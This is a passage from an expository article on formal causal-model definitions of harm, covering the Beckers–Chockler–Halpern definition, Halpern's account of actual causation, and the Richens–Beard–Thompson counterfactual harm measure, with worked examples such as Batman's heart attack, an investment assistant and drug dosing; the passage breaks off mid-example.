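# The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition of harm: causal models, default utility and degrees of harm

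## Harm and causation before 2022

The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern (BCH) definition of harm is a formal account of when an event harms someone. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, whose work lies between philosophy and computer science, introduced it in 2022. It uses causal models, which are sets of variables joined by equations. An event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than some contrasting outcome and is also below a default level of well-being. This definition covers only whether an event harms someone, but the same three researchers later extended it to amounts of harm, uncertain outcomes and groups. Earlier in 2022, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson had proposed a rival measure of harm that also uses causal models but compares a person's outcome with what a default action would have brought her.

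In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern sought a formal definition of harm for a practical reason. Medicine, law and regulation all rely on the concept. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and stakeholders told the Commission that the word needed defining. Human decision-makers can rely on an informal understanding of harm, but automated ones need an explicit definition. Philosophers had been trying to define harm for some time but had reached little agreement.

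### The comparative account and its two problems

Most of that literature starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) compares our world with the possible world that differs least from it except that the event does not occur. The event is harmful for a person overall if they are better off in that world than in ours. An event can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall, because gains in other respects may outweigh the harm.

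The account is simple, and it applies to earthquakes as easily as to assaults. It also separates harm from blame. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Hanna quotes on this point, remarks that a boulder harms the person it falls on in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect how blameworthy he is but not the injury.

Bradley nevertheless concluded in a 2012 article that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. He called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. He considered two problems very serious.

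One problem for the comparative account is preemption, where one cause brings about a result before another can do so. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he still been alive, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, which hardly anyone will accept. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008; journal version 2005) take a similar case from the legal literature, in which two fires advance on a house. Fire A burns it down, and fire B would have done so soon afterwards. Many juries would still call fire A the actual cause of the damage.

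Bradley also objects that the account does not distinguish harming a person from failing to benefit her. If Batman decides to keep golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the decision is a harm on this account.

Hanna thinks neither problem is obviously fatal to the comparative account. He points out that the account does not count every withheld benefit as a harm, because in the closest world where an agent does not decide against giving a gift, the agent may never have thought of giving it. If the agent was going to give the gift and then changed his mind, Hanna accepts that this harms the intended recipient, if only a little. For preemption, he relies on the distinction between overall harm and harm in some respect. Readers who share his intuitions can keep the comparative account.

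The account implies too little harm in preemption cases and too much in cases of failure to benefit. Raising or lowering the amount of lost welfare that counts as harm would therefore fix at most one of these problems. The BCH definition handles them separately, using a better notion of cause for preemption and a default level of well-being for failures to benefit.

### Bontly's contrasts

The closest forerunner of the BCH definition is an account that T. D. Bontly published in 2016, in *Causes, Contrasts, and the Non-Identity Problem*. (The non-identity problem is the puzzle of how an act can harm people who would never have existed without it.) Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the expanded journal version of their 2022 paper, restate the account roughly as follows. An event e harms a person exactly when there are two states of affairs, s and s′, such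 that

- e, rather than some contrast event e′, causes s rather than s′; and
- the person is worse off in s than in s′.

Context determines the alternatives to e. Carlson and Johansson (2019), in *Bontly on Harm and the Nonidentity Problem*, quote Bontly as saying that, unless the speaker names a contrast, the alternatives are the possible actions we are willing to take seriously. They also report his claim that the account handles preemption, but they do not examine that claim.

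Bontly asks whether the heart attack, rather than its absence, caused Batman to be dead rather than alive, instead of asking whether Batman would have been better off without it. Most people would answer yes, but that answer depends on what "caused" means. If it means only that the effect would not have happened otherwise, Bontly's account fails for the same reason as the comparative one, because the cannonball would have killed Batman anyway. Contrasts also do not by themselves solve the problem of failures to benefit. Batman's keeping the clubs rather than handing them over causes Robin to lack them rather than have them, and Robin is worse off for it, so the account counts this as harm. Bontly could avoid that result only by arguing that handing them over was never a serious alternative, which is hard to maintain because Batman had been about to do it.

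Beckers and colleagues kept the structure of Bontly's account but replaced "worse off" with numerical utilities, added a default utility, and defined causation formally. They noted with some surprise that no earlier definition of harm had used causal models, although most involved causality at some level.

### Causal models

A causal model describes a situation with variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Social scientists have long used such structural equations, which seem to go back to Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Judea Pearl developed the framework used here in the 1990s.

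Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, illustrate structural equations with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

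L, MD and FF are endogenous variables, meaning that the equations determine their values. Exogenous variables represent whatever the modeller takes as given. The fire example needs only one, U, with values (i, j), where i determines whether lightning strikes and j determines whether the arsonist drops the match. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, so L = 1 and MD = 1, and the forest burns under either equation.

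A causal model M consists of a signature and a set of functions. The signature lists the outside variables, the inside variables and the possible values of each. Each inside variable X has a function that gives its value from the values of all the other variables. Like most others in this literature, Beckers and colleagues consider only models without feedback, whose variables can be ordered so that later ones never influence earlier ones. Each context then has exactly one solution, found by computing the variables in that order. The models are deterministic, but one can represent uncertainty about the facts by assigning probabilities to contexts without changing the functions.

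The equality sign in these equations works like an assignment in a computer program. If X = Y + U, with Y = 3 and U = 2, then X is 5. Forcing X to be 10 by some outside means leaves Y at 3. This asymmetry is what lets the equations answer counterfactual questions. To find out what would have happened had X taken the value x, one deletes the equation for X, writes X = x in its place and solves the model again. That operation is an intervention, although no person need carry it out. The notation is as follows:

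- (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u.
- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that φ is true in the same context once an intervention has set X to x.

In the fire model with context (1, 1), setting MD to 0 removes the match. If either source is enough to start the fire, FF = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest still burns. In the wet forest, where the fire needs both sources, FF = min(1, 0) = 0 and there is no fire.

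A causal model can represent an omission as easily as an act, by giving a variable the value 0 when the act is not performed. Halpern and Pearl discuss a doctor who forgets to treat a sick boy, Billy, on Monday, so that Billy is still ill on Tuesday. In the obvious model, the missing treatment is a cause of Billy's illness on Tuesday. The hospital's 99 other doctors did not treat Billy either. Each one's inaction is also a cause if the modeller includes variables for them; otherwise, their inaction is part of the context and cannot be a cause.

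Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation using models that already contain causal equations is not circular, because the equations describe only what would happen under various interventions, not what actually caused what. Actual causation is a relation between particular events, and the definitions specify when it holds, given the equations and the facts of the case.

### But-for causes and actual causes

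The oldest test for causation is the but-for test that lawyers use. X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ and there is another value x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ. In words, X = x and φ both happened, and there is another value of X with which φ would not have happened.

Beckers and colleagues use the same notation to translate the comparative account of harm. Let O be a variable for the outcome, each value of which has a utility for the person concerned. The event X = x counterfactually harms her if there are outcomes o and o′ and an alternative x′ such that

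- C1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ O = o, so that x and o are what actually occurred;
- C2: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′](O = o′), so that o′ would have followed from x′;
- C3: the utility of o is lower than the utility of o′.

Hanna considers only the closest world without the event, whereas the translated account allows any alternative in the model that leads to something better. If an act falls between a milder option and a harsher one, it harms its victim on the translated account because the milder option would have been better. On Hanna's version, the answer would depend on which option was closer. Both versions use the but-for test for causation, so both fail in cases of preemption.

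Researchers had already faced the same problem in defining causation. David Lewis used preemption to argue that an effect need not depend counterfactually on its cause, a conclusion that Beckers and colleagues describe as now universally accepted. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl, in work first published in 2001, proposed applying the but-for test under a contingency, with some other variables held at chosen values. If Billy is assumed not to throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on whether Suzy throws, so her throw passes the test.

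Billy also passes the test for being a cause if we suppose that Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl needed another, fairly complicated clause to exclude him, and they had to revise that clause in 2005 after a counterexample.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the intricate clause unnecessary by letting the test hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. He observes that when people argue that Suzy broke the bottle, they point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. The test therefore cannot suppose that Billy did not throw, because he did. It can hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit the bottle, and given that fact, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown.

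Beckers and colleagues adopt this modified definition, which Halpern restated in a 2016 book, and make it contrastive to match Bontly's account. In their version, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ in (M, u) if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the effect both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w, so that (M, u) ⊨ W = w, for which (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]φ′. Here φ′ must be incompatible with φ. In words: switch X to its contrast value, hold the variables in W where they actually were, and the contrasting effect comes about.
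- **AC3.** X is minimal. If X stands for several variables together, no smaller selection from them would do.

The set W is the contingency. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Halpern proves that every single-variable but-for cause is an actual cause under his definition and its two predecessors. An event is an actual cause under Halpern's original definition exactly when some pair of contrasts makes it one under the contrastive definition.

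The contrasts make the effect more precise. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest too wet to burn in May, and lightning ignites it in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain is therefore a cause of the forest's burning in June rather than in May, but not of its burning rather than not burning. Claims of harm need the same precision, since a broken leg is worse than no injury but better than death.

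AC3, the minimality condition, removes irrelevant parts from a cause. If dropping a lit match caused the fire, then dropping a lit match and sneezing would also satisfy AC1 and AC2, but AC3 excludes the sneeze. The condition has a less obvious consequence in the forest-fire example where lightning and a match both occur and either is enough. Holding either at its actual value of 1 keeps the fire burning whatever happens to the other, so neither is an actual cause by itself. The cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". Beckers and colleagues worded AC3 somewhat differently in 2022 and in 2024, but a cause that consists of a single variable trivially satisfies both versions, and their examples have causes of that kind.

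The restriction to actual values makes the definition stricter than its predecessors, which is mostly an improvement. Halpern gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the older definitions, the antidote was a cause of the drinker's survival, because one could suppose that the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, because there was no poison, though it is still part of a cause together with the absence of poison. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, so he proposes judging definitions by their usefulness. The evidence for his definition is a long series of examples on which it agrees with most people's judgement. Beckers and colleagues support their definition of harm with the same kind of evidence.

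### Batman's heart attack, worked through

In Batman's case H is 1 if he has a heart attack, C is 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D is 1 if he dies. Beckers and colleagues add two variables for the way in which he dies. S is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, and K is 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations are

- S = H: the heart attack, if it comes, is fatal;
- K = ¬S ∧ C: the ball kills him if it hits him and the heart attack has not already done so;
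- D = S ∨ K: he dies if either of them kills him.

The context makes H = 1 and C = 1. The equations then give S = 1, K = 0, because the man is already dead and cannot be killed again, and D = 1. The table shows these values under three interventions.

| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H ← 0, with K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
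| C ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bradley's objection, stated formally, is that the heart attack fails both the but-for test (the second row) and C3. Without the heart attack, S drops to 0 and the cannonball kills instead, so K rises to 1 and D does not change. C3 fails because the outcome is death either way, so its utility is the same.

The row below it applies AC2 with W = {K}. The definition allows K to be held at 0 because that is its actual value. With H set to 0 and K held at 0, neither S nor K is 1, and Batman lives. AC1 holds because H = 1 and D = 1 are both true, and AC3 holds trivially for a single variable. So the heart attack, rather than its absence, is an actual cause of Batman's being dead rather than alive. (Both versions of the paper print "alive rather than dead" here, evidently by mistake.) Once utilities are added, the heart attack is also a harm on the BCH definition.

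The definition rules out the cannonball as a cause of Batman's death, as it should. Setting C to 0 changes nothing else, as the last row shows, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't help, because H and S were both 1, which keeps Batman dead, and K was already 0. The cannonball isn't part of a cause either. Setting both H and C to 0 would save Batman, but setting H alone to 0 is enough when K is held at 0, so minimality excludes C.

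Holding K at 0 switches off the backup, so that the heart attack's own contribution shows. The resulting situation may seem odd, since Batman has no heart attack, is struck by the flaming ball and survives. It is not a prediction of what would have happened. Halpern and Pearl describe the aim as admitting only those contingencies that do not interfere with the causal process actually at work.

A stronger worry is that K presupposes the answer, since a variable for "killed by the cannonball" already seems to state what caused the death. Halpern and Pearl raise this worry about the rock-throwing story, which has the same structure. They concede that a single variable with the values "intact", "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock" would border on cheating, so they index the variables by time instead. In Batman's case, one variable represents his being dead at the first instant,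 which equals H. Another represents the ball's killing him at the second, which requires that the ball hit him and that he not be dead already. He is dead by the second instant if he died at either. These are the original equations with "dead at the first instant" in place of S, so they give the same result, and they refer to causes of death only in requiring that a victim be alive to be killed.

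The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a coarser model with only H, C and D, and the equation D = H ∨ C, Batman's case is indistinguishable from the forest fire with two sufficient sources, so the heart attack is only part of a cause.

Holding a variable fixed can also give the wrong verdict. In a variant of the coffee story that Halpern takes from Christopher Hitchcock, the bodyguard puts in the antidote, and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The drinker survives, but he would also have survived without the antidote, because there would have been no poison. The but-for test therefore gives the intuitive answer that the antidote did not save him. AC2, however, allows the poison to be held at its actual value. If the antidote is then removed, the drinker dies, so the antidote counts as an actual cause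 of his survival. The same step gave the right verdict on Batman's heart attack, and Halpern accepts that in this case his definition must also take into account what is normal.

Normality matters more generally because a definition of causation based only on patterns of dependence cannot separate some factors that philosophers treat differently. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner who goes away in a hot, dry spell. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers' death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way, but some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are and let the ranking influence what counts as a cause. Beckers and colleagues leave this ranking out of their analysis of harm. When two cases have the same equations and utilities but only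 one seems to involve harm, they account for the difference by giving the cases different default utilities.

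## Richens, Beard and Thompson's measure of April 2022

Six months before the BCH definition appeared, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual comparative account into a quantitative measure in *Counterfactual harm*. They kept the account's but-for comparison, which Beckers and colleagues would later replace. But asking how someone would have fared "without" an action leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so the RBT measure requires whoever asks about harm to name a default action.

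Richens, Beard and Thompson worked at DeepMind, Comind and Babylon and were concerned with automated decisions, especially medical ones. They wanted to know whether an agent's action caused harm and how much, how much harm to expect from an action before taking it, and how to weigh that harm against the expected benefit. Recovery rates alone are not enough to answer these questions, because two treatments can have the same recovery rate even though only one of them kills patients who would have lived without treatment.

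### Harm and benefit

Their model has an action A, outcomes Y that the action can influence, and background variables X that it cannot, such as a patient's medical history. A utility function U(a, x, y) represents the preferences of the person affected. The agent may have other goals and may not know these preferences. The model also assigns a probability to each context, so the same action can turn out well for one patient and badly for another.

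Suppose the agent did a in circumstances x, and y followed. Let ā be the default action, and let Y_ā be the outcome under an intervention that sets the action to ā. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have brought. (For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum.) The calculation takes three steps.

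1. Rule out every context that does not fit x or in which a would not have led to y, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.
2. In each remaining context, set the action to ā and solve the equations to find y\*.
3. Subtract the actual utility from the utility of the default outcome, count any negative result as zero, and average using the rescaled probabilities.

If utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying, the harm to a patient who dies after a treatment is the probability that this particular patient would have lived under the default. The harm to a patient who survives is zero.

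Benefit reverses the subtraction:

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y\*)}.

Harm and benefit can both be positive for the same person if what happened leaves open whether she would have done better or worse under the default. To estimate the harm of an action in advance, one averages h over the action's possible outcomes, which gives the expected harm, E[h | a, x].

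Under this definition, a person can be harmed without ending up badly off. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half her winnings to a thief. She is still rich, but the theft harmed her because she would have been richer without it. The BCH definition counts the theft as harm only if the default utility is set high enough.

In the paper's investment example, Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20. The default is to leave the investment unchanged, and Alice's utility is her return in dollars. If the assistant multiplies the investment by 20, a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss, so the harm is $1,900 and the benefit is zero. A $100 gain becomes a $2,000 gain, so the benefit is $1,900. Over all possible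 returns, the expected harm is about $158 and the expected benefit is about $2,058.

### Why expected utility is indifferent to harm

The difference between those two averages is $1,900, which is also the difference between the expected return with the multiplied investment ($2,000) and without it ($100). Theorem 1 of the paper states that this always holds:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

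To prove the theorem, let d be the utility of the actual outcome minus the utility of the default outcome in the same context. The benefit is max{0, d} and the harm is max{0, −d}, so benefit minus harm is always d. Averaging over all contexts gives the result.

The left side depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each action separately, which a randomised trial can measure. The split on the right depends on which outcomes the same person would have under each action. A treatment that raises the survival rate by ten percentage points has the same expected utility whether it saves ten patients in a hundred and kills none, or saves thirty and kills twenty.

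An agent who maximises expected utility therefore does not care about harm as such. If one action has c more expected harm than another and also c more expected benefit, the two amounts cancel by Theorem 1, so both actions have the same expected utility and the agent is indifferent between them. If the extra benefit were slightly larger than c, the agent would prefer the more harmful action, however large c was.

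Richens and colleagues therefore replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

in which λ is the agent's harm aversion. By Theorem 1 its expected value is

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x].

The agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it gains at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. With λ = 0 it is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and with λ = 1 it requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. A negative λ would make it seek harm.

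Harm aversion sounds like risk aversion, but the two can lead to different choices. Suppose Alice's assistant can also make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment, which gives her $80.

- An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20.
- A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade. When its risk aversion is low it multiplies the investment, and once the multiple exceeds about 0.003 it cancels.
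- A harm-averse assistant multiplies by 20 as long as λ is below about 11.9, and makes the clever trade when λ is higher.

The clever trade can only help Alice, but the risk-averse assistant rejects it because the trade leaves the market's ups and downs in place, and a penalty on variance counts them as if the assistant had caused them. The penalty on harm excludes losses that Alice would have suffered anyway. The threshold of 11.9 is surprisingly high, though. An assistant that requires eleven units of benefit for every unit of harm will still stake twenty times Alice's money, because the gamble offers about thirteen. This is partly because the example measures her utility in dollars, so losing the two-thousandth dollar is no worse than losing the first. A harm-averse assistant still needs a utility function that reflects how much large losses hurt.

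Richens and colleagues also consider agents that maximise a score computed only from actions, circumstances and outcomes. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any such score there is a changed environment in which the agent can choose one action even though another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

### Choosing the default action

In Richens and colleagues' theory, anyone measuring harm must specify the default action, along with the causal model, the utility function and, optionally, a restriction to certain causal paths. They compare harm with the effect of a treatment, which is also undefined without a baseline. A drug may work better than a placebo but worse than the standard drug, and the definition of a treatment effect does not determine which comparison a researcher should make.

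The default action can be something other than doing nothing. In an appendix, Richens, Beard and Thompson go through several medical cases and pick the default that each question seems to imply.

| What happens | Default they choose | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor omits the treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies | The required treatment | Above zero |
| A bystander with no duty of care does not treat the patient, who dies | Not treating | Zero |
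| A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug | No treatment | Above zero |

The doctor who omits the treatment and the bystander may do the same thing with the same result, but only the doctor had a duty to act. The choice of default reflects that difference. The bystander failed to benefit the patient, which may still be morally wrong.

In the allergic reaction case, the doctor was supposed to give the drug under the guidelines, so giving it would be the obvious default if norms alone decided. The measure would then show no harm, because it would compare giving the drug with itself. Richens and colleagues instead choose no treatment as the default, because they take the question to be about the drug, regardless of what the doctor should have done. This reading is sensible, but it means that the choice of default depends on norms in some cases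 and on the wording of the question in others, and they give no general rule for deciding which applies.

They use this freedom to answer Bradley's golf clubs example. If Batman has no obligation to give the clubs to Robin, the default is that he keeps them, so keeping them does not harm Robin. But when a customer has already paid for clubs, the default is that the shop clerk hands them over, so refusing harms the customer. Someone who takes Batman's earlier plan to give the clubs away as the default will instead agree with Hanna that Batman harmed Robin by changing his mind.

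One could remove the dependence on a default by computing the harm against every possible alternative and taking the largest figure. Richens and colleagues considered and rejected this because, in all the examples they examined, it gave results they did not want. Beckers and colleagues later objected to leaving the choice of default to whoever is asking about the harm.

In some applications the baseline is clear. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help human experts make predictions, and compares each assisted prediction with the one the expert would have made alone. Such a system can cause harm only when the expert would have been right without it.

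### Total harm, direct harm and the robbery

Specifying a default does not solve the problem of preemption. If the default is that Batman has no heart attack, the cannonball would kill him anyway, so the heart attack does no harm by this measure.

An earlier version of *Counterfactual harm* dealt with this by counting utility over time. Alice shoots Bob a moment before a fireball would have killed him. Bob gets one unit of utility for each of the moments 0, 1 and 2 at which he is alive. If Alice doesn't shoot, he is alive at moments 0 and 1 and dies at moment 2, for a total of 2. If she shoots, he is alive only at moment 0, for a total of 1, so the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues refused to count the further life Bob would have had if there had been no fireball. They compared counting it to blaming a killer for the loss of years after the victim would have died of old age.

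On this accounting, Batman's heart attack harms him, but only by depriving him of a millisecond of life. This answers the objection that the comparative account implies no harm at all, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the heart attack harmed him gravely.

Definition 9 of the final version is also a measure of harm, but a path-specific one, which separates the effects an action has by different routes. One chooses links in the causal model to block. A variable at the end of a blocked link behaves as though the agent had performed the actual action, while everything else responds to the default. The harm is the amount by which the actual utility falls short of the utility in this mixed situation. Blocking no links gives the total harm, and blocking every route except the one of interest gives what Richens and colleagues call direct harm.

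They apply it to a robbery. Alice robs Bob. Eve also intends to rob him, and does so if and only if Alice does not. Bob's utility is 2 if nobody robs him and 1 after Alice's robbery. Let AB be 1 if Alice robs Bob and EB be 1 if Eve does. EB therefore depends on AB. The default is that Alice does not rob him.

- For the total harm, set AB to 0 and let Eve respond. EB becomes 1, and Bob ends up no better off than he actually is. The total harm is zero.
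- For the direct harm, block the link from AB to EB. Eve behaves as though Alice had robbed Bob, so EB stays at 0 even though AB is now 0. Nobody robs him, his utility is 2, and the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1.

Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob, so direct harm seems to be the right measure here. Richens and colleagues then describe another case with the same causal structure. Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. His utility is 1 if Alice shoots him and 0 if Eve tortures him. The direct harm of the shot is again 1, but its total harm is max{0, 0 − 1} = 0. They think total harm is the morally relevant measure in this case, because Alice fired to change what Eve would do.

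Neither total harm nor direct harm therefore fits both cases. Always using total harm would imply that Alice did not harm Bob by robbing him, while always using direct harm would imply that she harmed him by sparing him the torture. Richens and colleagues conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until the speaker specifies which kind of harm they mean. They cite psychological research in which people attributed harm more readily to someone who caused it directly than to someone who caused it as a side effect. The same choice arises in a badly run trial whose untreated patients receive extra care. Comparing the treatment directly with a placebo requires blocking the causal path through that care.

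Richens and colleagues note in the version published at NeurIPS that their measure covers natural events as well as actions, so one can apply the path-specific calculation to the heart attack in the Batman example. The default is "no heart attack", and the calculation blocks the heart attack's influence on K, the variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman. K stays at 0, so Batman lives, and the direct harm is the whole difference in utility between life and death.

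The blocked path here serves the same purpose as the contingency in Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Halpern's definition allows any contingency that passes the test, but anyone using the RBT measure must specify which paths count, and critics can question that choice too.

### Finding a less harmful dose

Richens and colleagues tried out the measure on an existing statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale. They took that reduction as the patient's utility and a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%, and halving the harm reduced the effect by 0.2%.

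These savings are possible because the average effect is nearly flat around its peak, while the variation between responses keeps growing with the dose. For this kind of model the expected harm has an exact formula. Let ΔU be the average gain over the default and Δσ the change in the standard deviation, and let z = ΔU / |Δσ|. Then

E[h] = |Δσ| · n(z) − ΔU · N(−z),

where n is the density of the standard normal distribution and N(−z) is the probability of a value below −z. When z is large, a small increase in the spread can multiply the harm while hardly changing the average.

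The percentages start from a very low base, however. At 19.3 mg, the formula with the parameters printed in the paper gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would do worse than with no drug. Because the expected harm is so small, it takes a λ of 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. Richens and colleagues defend this large value by arguing that medicine usually demands a high ratio of benefit to harm.

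The harm figure also rests on assumptions that the trials behind the model could not test, because the harm depends on each patient's outcomes at both doses and no patient takes both at once. One assumption is that a patient's unexplained variation would have been the same at a dose of zero, so that it cancels out of the comparison. Another is that the two random quantities that govern the response to the drug are independent, which Richens and colleagues say they assume for simplicity.

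The measure needs a causal model with no hidden common causes of the action and the outcome. If the model is unknown, data on the outcomes of each action can still give an upper bound on the harm. For example, if the only outcomes are survival and death, the probability that a patient would live untreated but die treated is no higher than either the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it. An agent can use the upper bound in place of h in the harm-penalised utility. It will then give up some benefits unnecessarily, but will not accept more harm per unit of benefit than its λ allows.

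## The yes-or-no definition of October 2022

Beckers and colleagues posted their definition online on 11 October 2022. They say in a footnote that a talk by Richens, which one of them attended, made them look carefully at harm. Their definition uses a default level of well-being where the RBT measure uses a default action. It gives a yes-or-no answer, regardless of how far below the default someone falls.

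### The causal utility model

Beckers and colleagues bring well-being into a causal model by adding an outcome variable, a utility function (util) and a default utility (d). They call the result a causal utility model, M = ((U, V, R), F, util, d). The signature (U, V, R) and the equations F are those of an ordinary causal model.

- One of the endogenous variables, O, represents the outcome for the person concerned.
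- The function util gives each value of O a number, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.
- The default utility d is a number on the same scale.

An action usually affects several things that matter to a person. Beckers and colleagues combine them in the outcome variable O and allow interventions only on the outcome as a whole, because they do not want to examine how one part of an outcome affects another.

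The utilities are normally those of the person affected, but they need not be. If a parent refuses to give a child ice cream, one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. The default utility can also vary with the context, so it is formally a function from contexts to numbers, but a single number is enough for all the examples in the paper.

### The three conditions

Suppose X = x and O = o actually happened in (M, u). Then X = x harms the person if some alternative value x′ meets two conditions.

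- **H1.** util(o) < d.
- **H2.** Some outcome o′ has a higher utility than o, and X's being x instead of x′ is an actual cause of the outcome's being o instead of o′.

X = x strictly harms her if one more condition holds for the same x′.

- **H3.** util(o) ≤ util(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′, so that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′](O = o″).

"Actual cause" in H2 has the contrastive sense defined by AC1 to AC3. The outcome o′ is the result of switching X to x′ while holding some contingency at its actual values, so it may be an outcome that would not really have occurred. The outcome o″ is the result of switching X to x′ and letting everything else respond. If the contingency is empty, o′ and o″ are the same.

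H1 separates harm from failure to benefit by excluding events that leave the person at or above the default, even if an alternative would have left her much better off. H2 excludes events that did not cause the outcome, such as the cannonball that hit Batman's corpse, and events whose alternatives lead to nothing better. Checking H2 means searching through alternatives and contingencies, which can take very long in a large model. H3 affects only whether a harm is strict. A harm is not strict relative to an alternative that would have left the person worse off than she is now.

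If the default is the utility of being alive, Batman's heart attack meets all three conditions. First, his death is below that default. Second, if K is held at 0, he would have survived without the heart attack, which is a better outcome. Third, if K is not held fixed, he would have died even without the heart attack, which is an equally bad outcome.

### Golf clubs and tips

In Bradley's golf clubs case, let GGC be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them. Let O be 1 if Robin gets them and 0 if he does not. The equation is O = GGC. Batman keeps the clubs, so GGC = 0 and O = 0. Switching GGC to 1 makes O = 1, which Robin would prefer, so H2 holds without any contingency. On the comparative account, this is already enough for harm.

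Beckers and colleagues set the default at util(O = 0), because nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect golf clubs. H1 requires the actual utility to be lower than the default, and here the two are equal, so Batman did not harm Robin.

They then add that Batman is a professional golfer, that Robin has been his reliable caddy for years, and that Batman has bought him a set of clubs at the start of every past season. Given this background, the default is plausibly util(O = 1). With that default, H1 holds and keeping the clubs harms Robin.

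Their other example is a customer who considers tipping a waiter but decides not to. In the United States, waiters depend on tips for much of their income and almost always get them, so the default is the utility of getting a tip, and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is the utility of not getting one, so the customer does not harm the waiter.

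The clubs and tip examples have the same causal structure and can be given the same utilities, so the default utility d alone accounts for their different verdicts. Richens and colleagues obtain similar pairs of verdicts by changing the default action.

### The car that hit the fence

Beckers and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how harm and strict harm can differ. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. It could alert the driver, Bob, but its built-in standard allows a driver ten seconds to react, and the collision is eight seconds away, so it steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. If the car had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Manufacturers adopted the ten-second standard in response to a recommendation by the British law commissions that they, rather than drivers, should be responsible for such crashes.

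The utility of the outcome equals the value of O, which is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he has the injury from the fence and 0 if he has the injuries from a collision. Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car and F be 1 if Bob's car steers for the fence. FH and CH record whether it hits the fence and whether it hits the stationary car. The equations are

- F = C: the car steers for the fence only because something is in its way;
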